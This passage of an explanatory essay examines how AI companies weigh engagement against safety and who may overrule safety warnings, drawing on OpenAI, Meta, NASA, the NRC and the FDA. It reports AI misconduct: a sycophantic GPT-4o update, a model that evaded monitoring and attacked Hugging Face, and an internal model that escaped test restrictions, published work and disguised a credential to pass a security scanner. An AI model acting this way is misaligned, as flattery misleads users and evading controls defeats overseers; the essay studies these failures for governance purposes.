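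In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. Using this kind of data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It had also raised the number of daily users, an effect that one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the side effects of using the data and could now have the benefits.

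He may have been right, since a company can use feedback more carefully the second time. A growth target also doesn't prove that anyone lowered a safety standard. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* cites a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence during the later stages of training, even though research was supposed to be separate from the rest of the company. The pressure continued. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Employees who have a numerical goal for growth and none for harm know that their managers will ask about growth.

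### Meta's chatbots and its history with rankings

At Meta, the best-known documents concern chatbots and children. In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

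Reuters also reported, citing two people familiar with the meetings, that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg scolded managers for moving too cautiously on chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. According to internal messages that the state of New Mexico filed in court and Reuters described in January 2026, child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots that played minors. In another message, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for a parental control to turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

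Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. It said that even the documents the state chose showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users, and that adults not be able to create underage ones for romance. That January, Meta also announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

These messages are weaker evidence that Meta traded safety for engagement, because an opponent in a lawsuit selected them and the public has not seen usage figures like those for HH. The rulebook raises a different worry, because the people whose job was to object had signed it.

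The New Mexico suit was mainly about social media. The jury returned a $375 million verdict, finding that Meta had hidden the full extent of its apps' effects on mental health, and a judge later added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). These outcomes don't establish whether Meta's chatbots were safe, but they show how expensive a gain in engagement can become.

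Facebook had faced the measurement problem years earlier. In January 2018 it changed its news feed ranking to favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares among friends. The company presented the change as good for people's wellbeing. According to internal memos that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, its own data scientists found that the new ranking favoured angry posts because they attract plenty of comments. They proposed weakening the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg would not apply the fix widely if it meant a material loss on the interaction measure. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but doesn't address whether the ranking made them worse.

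Facebook once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, and in 2020 it cut the weight to zero. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. Staff had argued for years about a trade-off between safety and engagement that barely existed in this case. An AI company should therefore test a less flattering version of its model before it assumes that users will leave.

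### Harm measures that can stop a launch

The simplest remedy is to count harm in every A/B test and let a bad result stop the launch, regardless of the other figures. The company shouldn't combine harm and engagement into one score. In the invented trial, a 0.8-point rise in daily visits would outweigh a rise of 0.035 percentage points in delusions unless the company gave delusions an enormous weight.

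How the rule treats uncertainty is just as important. Suppose a company stops a launch only if a trial shows a statistically significant rise in harm. If the trial enrols 10,000 people per group and finds seven cases under the old version and 11 under the new, chance could easily explain the difference, so the launch would go ahead. The smaller the trial, the easier it would be to pass. This rule would wrongly put the burden of proof on the people warning of harm, as happened to the Columbia engineers.

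The company could instead require the trial to rule out a rise it has decided in advance is unacceptable. If that rise were from 0.07% to 0.105%, the company would launch the update only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was below 0.035 percentage points. With about 90,000 people in each group, an update that was no worse than the old version would have an 80% chance of passing. An update would usually fail a small trial, so the product team would have a reason to run a large enough one.

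Such a measure works only while engineers leave it out of training. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Adler warns that a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If engineers adjusted version B until it passed the delusion test, it might learn to doubt theories about number plates but keep praising theories about radio signals. A separate team could keep some test conversations private and replace them regularly.

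A harm measure also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, or those too rare to show up in a trial, so the company still needs a rule for weighing testers' judgement. It could ask each expert tester, before they see the A/B results, to answer yes or no to whether the update should launch and give a reason. A few clear objections would then be harder to dismiss than a general sense that something was off.

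### Pay and reporting lines

Staff have less reason to explain away a warning when their pay doesn't depend on the launch. In November, Georgetown Law (2025) recommended separating revenue decisions from decisions about model safety, making named executives responsible for sycophancy, and tying the performance reviews of employees and leaders to safety outcomes as well as growth. In a December letter, dozens of state attorneys general asked AI companies for the same separation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force, though they can strengthen a later lawsuit by showing that a company was warned.

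Tying pay to safety can backfire. If the head of a product loses a bonus whenever users report delusions, the easiest way to protect the bonus is to make reporting harder. Rewarding things that managers can't improve by staying ignorant would be safer. The invented company could check whether managers answered concerns by their deadlines, and whether someone outside the team agrees with how a random sample of cases was closed.

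Separate reporting lines have a clearer purpose, since the tester who judges version B shouldn't depend for promotion on the manager who has to raise daily visits. But testers who sit apart from the product team may see a candidate version only when it is nearly finished, and colleagues may treat them as outsiders. Managers in the deaf-effect experiments were more willing to ignore a warning from someone they saw as an outsider. To reduce these problems, testers could work alongside the product team every day while someone outside the team decides their pay.

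None of this removes the company's overall interest in growth. Executives who answer for both safety and revenue will still feel the conflict, and the same business funds even a separate safety team. Incentives can make an honest assessment more likely to reach those executives, but can't make them act on it.

### What later launches show about OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch would have required it to take the testers' doubts about HH much more seriously. In July 2025 the Georgetown brief noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

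GPT-5's release the next month is the best evidence that something had changed. In its safety report for the model, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model a score of 0.052, where lower is better. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 colder, and OpenAI would have been less likely to release it if all that mattered was how much users liked the model.

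OpenAI then partly retreated. It had removed GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5, but quickly restored the model for paying subscribers after a strong backlash during what Platformer described as a tumultuous week. In October Altman said that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised that adults could keep paying for it for the time being. It remained available until 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was withdrawn.

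OpenAI's promise about launches apparently did not stop it from bringing back GPT-4o, which it already knew to be sycophantic. The company could argue that restoring a product is different from launching one, that the users were adults who had chosen it, and that few people were affected. It said 0.1% of ChatGPT users chatted with GPT-4o each day, but that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and those who sought it out were probably among the most attached to it. OpenAI publicly said it was retiring the model because traffic had dwindled. According to To Vima, officials also said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. A stronger rule would apply the same test whenever a company makes a model available, including when it restores an old one.

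Smaller changes are harder to interpret. The default model OpenAI introduced in May 2026 asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Such questions can keep a conversation going, so OpenAI may have given up some engagement for its users' sake by cutting them. It could also have cut them only because many people found them annoying.

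The most useful evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back even though users liked it. Companies rarely announce products they decided not to release, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens, if at all. OpenAI could publish the number of candidate updates it has blocked over behaviour, with a short description of each fault, without revealing how it trains its models.

Courts may force OpenAI to disclose some of this. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company's records on user engagement and retention as part of a multistate investigation described in ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. In October eight states sued the company. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including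 by minors. OpenAI says it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them. No court has ruled on the claims, but the states' lawyers can now request records of the launch decisions and the figures executives had when they made them.

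## Deciding who may overrule a warning

The public accounts of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o don't name the person who approved it. A company can avoid that uncertainty by agreeing in advance who makes the final decision on a release. In the invented case, the company has paused the launch of version B while safety staff investigate. Suppose they confirm that version B encourages delusions far more often than version A and recommend against releasing it, but the product head still wants to launch on schedule. Someone then has to decide whether to release it.

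### Six possible deciders

| Who decides | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product head | Knows the product best and can decide within hours | Has a growth target and may be judging their own project |
| Safety head with a veto | Understands the evidence and has no launch target | May block too much because others bear the cost of delay, or too little to stay on good terms with the boss |
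| Committee | Combines several kinds of expertise | May be slow, and members may defer to the chair |
| Chief executive | Can weigh safety against everything else the company needs | Feels the commercial pressure most and often sees only summaries |
| Board of directors | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely and depends on management for information |
| Outside body | Doesn't profit from the launch | Needs time, expert staff and access to the company's evidence |

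The product head is the weakest choice to decide a disputed safety warning. It makes much more sense to give the safety head a veto, at least for a few days, because a short delay usually does little damage compared with a harmful launch. An unlimited veto is harder to defend. If version B also gave safer answers about medicine doses, blocking it would leave users exposed to another danger, and the safety head might not be the best person to weigh the two dangers.

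Safety experts also disagree with one another. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios investigation based on more than 20 interviews about OpenAI and Anthropic. Some experts believed people could stay in control of much more capable models, while others wanted to pause training. Different experts given a veto would therefore make very different decisions, and a chief executive who appoints the safety head can choose someone unlikely to use the veto.

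A committee depends less on one person's judgement, but its voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose five members judge each update independently. Each recognises 80% of harmful updates and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones:

| Votes needed to stop a launch | Harmful updates stopped | Harmless updates stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 23% |
| Three | 94% | 0.1% |
| Five | 33% | Almost none |

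A majority vote looks excellent here only because the members are assumed to judge independently. If all five read the same slide describing the delusions as "feedback on tone", they will probably make the same mistake, and the committee will be little better than one person. Members should read the original conversations and write down their votes before discussing the case.

A board can correct a chief executive who ignores the committee, if its directors are willing to. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI shed the directors who had tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023 and that his allies now fill the board. An outside investigation into the allegations against him produced no written report. A director who owes their seat to the chief executive may hesitate to reverse one of his decisions, though Altman's supporters could answer that a board and a chief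 executive need to trust each other.

Dividing this power among the safety head, the chief executive and the board works better than giving it all to one of them. The safety head could be allowed to pause a launch briefly, and only the chief executive could lift the pause, giving written reasons that the board can review. The person raising the alarm would then not have to win an argument before the launch was paused, and the company could still launch when the benefits justified it.

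### The Deployment Safety Board

A committee with the power to block a release can still fail if people can launch without asking it. Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had used an early version of it and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand.

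OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told them in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the records and found that it had approved only one.

Nobody held a vote on the model used in the Indian tests, so the committee had no chance to reject it. A company can make it harder to bypass the committee by using software that stops engineers from sending a new version to users until the committee's approval is on file. Toner discovered the discrepancy only because she asked for evidence, so directors should also be able to look up the approvals themselves.

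### Who decides under the published frameworks

The largest AI companies have published frameworks that assign decisions about their most dangerous models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or anyone the chief executive designates. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. OpenAI states that the leadership can decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

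This arrangement makes one person accountable and prevents a committee from delaying an urgent decision. But it does not stop the chief executive from delegating the decision to an executive with a stake in the launch. OpenAI promises to document the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, which helps dissenters find out whether the leadership followed the experts' advice.

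The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, to approve a decision. If they decide to go ahead with a model, they must first tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors. This gives the officer a real check on the chief executive, although the officer also works for the company. Anthropic reorganised the policy around regular risk reports in February 2026, so some of these steps may have changed.

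Google DeepMind is less specific about who decides. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go into general use only after an appropriate corporate governance body accepts the case that it is safe. Google has named several internal councils that might do this, so an employee who wanted to appeal a decision would first have to find out which council made it.

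| Framework | Who makes the final decision | Does it cover a chatbot that encourages delusions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a person they designate; the board can reverse the decision | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No, unless it is part of a catastrophic risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A corporate governance body | Only if it amounts to manipulation that causes severe harm on a large scale |

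The frameworks offer little help with the invented case because they cover only very serious harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework, saying that such risks did not meet the criteria and that it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Routine updates also fall outside the framework unless they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and version B might be more flattering than version A without being any more capable.

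OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). But this category, which comes from the EU's code of practice for advanced models, mainly concerns strategic attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It doesn't fit a chatbot that accidentally confirms one man's theory about number plates. It is reasonable to keep such cases away from a committee that handles biological weapons, since dozens of small disputes could distract it from the rare catastrophic one, but the company still needs to name someone to decide the small disputes.

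Written thresholds seem to influence decisions when they cover the danger in question. In August 2026 OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also expanded its tests of the safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, the company's first model to receive that rating.

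Even here, OpenAI's leadership had room for interpretation. Under the 2025 framework, the company was supposed to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead of halting development, it slowed it, and it was still linking to the 2025 version when it gave Astra the rating. OpenAI could reply that it merely "could not rule out" that Astra was critical, so the requirement to halt did not yet apply. A clearer rule would specify what happens while the company is unsure.

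### How NASA handles a formal dissent

After the shuttle accidents, NASA built a procedure for engineers who think a decision is wrong. Someone who disagrees can either accept the decision and support it, or raise a formal dissent. The dissent then goes through these steps:

1. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each position and its reasons, and what each recommends.
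2. Both sides approve the document and send it to the next level of management. They also notify the level above that.
3. The manager decides and puts the reasons in writing. The decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the head of NASA.

If time is short, the two sides can present the dispute together in person and write it up afterwards. A manager who receives the joint document sees the objection in words the objector has approved, whereas the managers who approved Challenger's launch never heard that engineers had objected. Notifying a second level of management also makes it harder for one manager to suppress the objection.

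NASA has independent technical authorities, who are engineers, safety specialists and medical officers whose authority and funding don't come from the project they are judging. A project manager who wants to accept a remaining safety risk needs the relevant authority's agreement. When lives are at stake, the people who will take the risk, such as astronauts, must also consent. An AI company can't ask every customer to consent to a hidden fault in a chatbot, so it has reason to be stricter about accepting the risk on their behalf.

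The head of NASA can still overrule the experts. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching until engineers had fixed more of the foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway. He argued that the foam mainly threatened the shuttle rather than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, and the shuttle returned safely.

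One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier safe flights hadn't shown that foam was harmless. But his decision was much easier to examine than a vague choice to carry on. He took responsibility for it by name and gave a reason that other people could test, and the crew had somewhere to go if he was wrong.

### Dissent at the nuclear and drug regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks people who weren't involved in a decision to review an employee's objection to it. The employee should first try to resolve the disagreement informally, and can then submit a written "differing professional opinion". If it qualifies, a senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people, and chooses one of them from names the employee suggests. The panel agrees with the employee on what the dispute is about, examines the evidence and writes a report. The manager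 then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top official. The employee can also ask the NRC to publish the case file.

Letting the dissenter suggest a panel member makes managers less likely to pick only people who agree with them. It is equally valuable for the dissenter and the managers to agree on the question the panel will answer. If an employee objects that version B encourages delusions, the panel should assess that rather than whether version B is polite.

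The procedure can be slow. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout. An AI company that took as long could replace the disputed chatbot several times before ruling on the objection.

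FDA staff put a scientific disagreement in writing, and supervisors at each level of the ordinary chain of command respond until it reaches the head of the relevant centre, such as the one for drugs. The dissenter can then appeal to an agency-wide review board, which mainly checks whether managers followed the proper process and gave the dissenting view a fair hearing. The board advises the FDA commissioner, who makes the decision. This narrower appeal avoids repeating the whole scientific review, but it may disappoint a dissenter whose view was heard fairly but wrongly rejected.

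A condition attached to overruling a warning has little force if nothing happens when it isn't met. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, against the advice of her scientific reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior official who thought the evidence inadequate, appealed, but Commissioner Robert Califf let the decision stand. The FDA published the memos from both sides and required the manufacturer to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The company missed the original 2021 deadline, and the drug stayed on sale.

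### How often dissenters prevail

There is little good evidence on how often these procedures change a decision. Griffin, the NRC and Califf all decided against the dissenters, but three well-known disputes can't be used to estimate a success rate. The most contentious cases attract the most attention, and a manager who quickly accepts an objection may leave no formal case. An agency could therefore resolve most disagreements in the dissenters' favour and still reject most of the objections that reach its leaders.

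If 90% of formal dissents succeeded, managers would probably be ignoring strong objections until someone dissented formally. Employees would reasonably conclude that the procedure was a waste of time if no dissent succeeded over many years. A company that tracks how often dissents succeed could learn more by also counting partial successes, such as an extra test, a smaller launch or an earlier review of the decision.

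### The emails about test monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives in 2026 about unmonitored tests and received a reply about the release schedule. The New York Times saw the messages, but its investigation, as reprinted by Business Standard, attributes the claim that OpenAI added no new security protocols to the employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's models later attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

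OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to the summary the Straits Times published with the same report. A month earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

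The emails show that employees gave a specific warning to executives who could act on it, and that the executives replied about the schedule. This would be just as troubling if no model had escaped. The emails don't show that anyone foresaw this attack, or that the employees had in mind the model that carried it out. The importance of the gap in monitoring became clear only in hindsight, and the public doesn't know how many other warnings the same executives received that month.

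Pachocki's explanation also differs from the one in the emails, but the two may be compatible, since an executive who thinks a model is weak won't think monitoring justifies a delay. A written override would have required the executives to state how dangerous they thought the model was, which would have shown whether they misjudged the danger or knowingly accepted it.

OpenAI now requires a new monitoring system when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, so a 30-day training run would take about 36 days on the same computers. The two employees may have wanted something that needed much less computing, but even a six-day delay would have mattered, and the executives were entitled to consider it. They should have weighed the delay against the risk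 instead of letting the release date settle the question.

### A pause that OpenAI did make

OpenAI has acted on other signs of trouble. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI staff used internally and that was built to work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions on its test environment and posted its work on a public website. In another case, it disguised a password-like credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour.

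OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it. The company then recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught far more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first few weeks.

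This is close to what a company should do with any confirmed safety signal. OpenAI paused first, then tested the remedy on the original failures before restarting. But the decision was easier than the one about version B, because the model had no paying customers and the evidence came from OpenAI's own logs rather than a colleague's intuition. OpenAI also wrote the account itself and did not report whether anyone had argued against the pause, so the episode can't show how the company handles a dispute between safety staff and executives.

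### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. When he resigned after three and a half years, he argued in The Atlantic that better rules would not be enough because the company's "culture is broken".

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay at length. Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping reactors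 or aircraft safe. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider large changes.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening its test environments and monitoring. It can point to the internal model and Astra as examples. It can also reasonably argue for learning from limited use, since that is how it found the faults its earlier tests had missed. The argument is weaker for a launch to hundreds of millions of people, because the first failure can harm many of them before anyone learns from it.

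Some online commentators distrusted Robinson's motives and wanted people who leave AI companies to disclose how much stock they hold or have sold. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. Neither point settles whether he was right about the lack of time, which outsiders could check if OpenAI published how long its safety staff have to review each launch. His essay is one person's view, but he had strong reasons to believe in the framework. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come partly from outside the company.

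### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside researchers work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release, so they could miss dangers that arose while the company was training the model or using it internally. They also couldn't see whether the company's own monitors worked.

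Anthropic announced the broadest access in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, would see much of what an employee sees. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, whom it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish |
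|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Its own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them |
| METR at OpenAI | Training and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its own findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, for six people over four months | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
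| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, over six weeks | An independent assessment of those tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these assessors has announced a power to stop a launch. They can influence a launch only by persuading the company or telling the public afterwards, so the terms of publication matter a great deal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

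One of Apollo's conditions is especially important for internal warnings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding. But if an employee told an assessor that an executive had dismissed a warning in a meeting, and no document proved it, OpenAI would decide whether the public could read about its own conduct.

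The terms are still better than those of an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

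None of this would help the invented employee much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers tests for manipulation, which come closest to the delusion problem, but the project assesses the quality of OpenAI's tests, not whether a particular model should launch. The other assessors focus mostly on models that might evade their developers' control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A company could keep control of the launch decision and still give the findings influence by promising to answer each serious one in writing before release.

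### Terms for a legitimate override

Sometimes a company should go ahead despite a safety recommendation. Suppose its current chatbot often gives dangerous answers about medicine doses. A new version makes far fewer of these mistakes but tends to encourage delusions, and engineers need three weeks to fix that without losing the improvement. The head of safety recommends waiting. The chief executive thinks wrong doses would hurt more people in those three weeks than delusions would, and decides to launch the new version to a tenth of users.

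That may be the right decision. For it to count as a legitimate override, it should meet at least these terms:

| Term | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Named decider | The chief executive signs personally; the product head cannot |
| Written reasons | The decision compares the estimated harm from wrong doses with the harm from delusions, and answers the safety head's objection |
| Expiry date | Users go back to version A after 21 days unless the chief executive makes a new decision |
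| Monitoring condition | Safety staff read conversations about delusions every day and can end the launch themselves if they find a credible case of serious harm |
| Right of appeal | The safety head or the employee can appeal to a designated director within one working day, and the launch waits for an answer |

Whoever signs a decision to overrule a warning should have authority over both the product and safety teams. If the chief executive could quietly delegate this to the product head, the decision would return to someone without authority over the safety team. The written reasons should address the objection, so "we need to keep to the schedule" would not be enough. The chief executive could consider the drawbacks of delay, but would have to say what they were and why they outweighed the risk to users.

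An expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming normal. NASA had no such safeguard when it came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals and foam as normal. The date works only if the company stops using version B by default when it arrives. If version B stayed in use until somebody objected again, a busy company could easily forget about the exception. Going back to version A would bring back the dosing errors, so the chief executive would have a reason to make sure the engineers finished on time.

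Monitoring has to account for how few users are at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a random sample of 1,000 users would probably include one such person or none. Reviewers should instead concentrate on conversations that a classifier has flagged, and check a few unflagged ones for cases it has missed. They also need the power to end the launch without asking the chief executive again, because otherwise the same person could overrule a second warning.

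The appeal has to be quick, and a full board might not meet for weeks, so the company could have one independent director on call, as hospitals do with senior doctors. The director would receive a joint document like NASA's, with the original conversations attached, and could uphold the override, change its conditions or suspend it until the full board met. If the director didn't answer in time, version B would stay off until someone did. In an emergency, such as a wave of poisonings caused by version A, the chief executive could launch version B first and have the director review the decision the same day.

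## Recording the decision and auditing the process

An override with an expiry date only works if people remember the date. In the invented case, the chief executive decides to give version B to a tenth of users for 21 days, against the advice of the head of safety. Three weeks later, the employee who raised the concern may have changed teams and the engineers may be busy with version C. Anyone who takes over needs to know what the company decided, why, and when the permission expires.

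### A complete log entry

The European Medicines Agency expects drug companies not only to keep an audit trail of each signal but also to have the evidence ready for inspection at any time. An AI company could keep a similar record in a signal log, with about a page for each serious case. Everything in this example is invented, including the dates:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and date | Employee concern, received 1 March; three support emails linked in a restricted system |
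| Model version | Version B as users had it in the A/B test, including its standing instructions; compared with version A |
| Evidence for | B praised the number-plate theory in 8 of 10 runs, A in 1 of 10. B endorsed the delusion in 18 of 50 test conversations, A in 6. A psychiatrist who didn't know which version wrote which reply found B's riskier in 15 of 20 pairs |
| Evidence against | Both versions draw 6 delusion-related complaints per 10,000 users. The three users may already have held their beliefs. No known injury |
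| Not tested | Very long conversations; languages other than English |
| Severity | "Limit": the company held the launch and stopped enlarging the A/B test on 3 March |
| Owner | The safety researcher on duty, who is outside the product team |
| Deadlines | First answer due 4 March, sent 3 March; decision due 10 March, made 9 March |
| Recommendation | Head of safety, 8 March: wait three weeks for a fix |
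| Decision | Chief executive, 9 March: override the recommendation and launch B to 10% of users on 11 March |
| Reasons | A gives dangerous answers to 40 of 1,000 test questions about medicine doses, B to 5. Over 21 days, B should prevent about 30 serious dosing injuries in this group and worsen about 10 cases of delusion. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three |
| Dissent | Head of safety: "The estimate for delusions is too low, because deluded users seldom complain." The director on call heard an appeal on 10 March, upheld the launch and added the last condition below |
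| Conditions | Safety staff read flagged conversations daily and can end the launch after one credible case of serious harm. Support staff forward every delusion-related email the same day |
| Review date | 25 March; users return to version A on 1 April unless the chief executive makes a new decision |

Given how rough the estimates in the "reasons" field are, the launch could prevent ten injuries and worsen 30 cases of delusion. The chief executive has therefore made a judgement, as is clear from the entry. At the review on 25 March, staff can compare the estimates with what has happened by then.

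The "model version" field should include the standing instructions because changing them can alter a chatbot's behaviour overnight, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company must also keep a working copy of each version, or nobody will be able to repeat the tests. Staff should add dated corrections instead of editing old entries, so that nobody can rewrite the recorded reasons to look better after an accident.

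Filling out a form this long for every minor concern would be a nuisance. If the first check finds nothing, the owner could record only the source, the version, the test, the reason for closing the case and what would justify reopening it.

### General Motors and the words it avoided

Some companies discourage this kind of writing because a court may read it later. At General Motors (GM), staff learned to avoid plain words about danger while a fatal fault went uncorrected for more than a decade. The ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of the "run" position on the road, which stalled the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports a toll of 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

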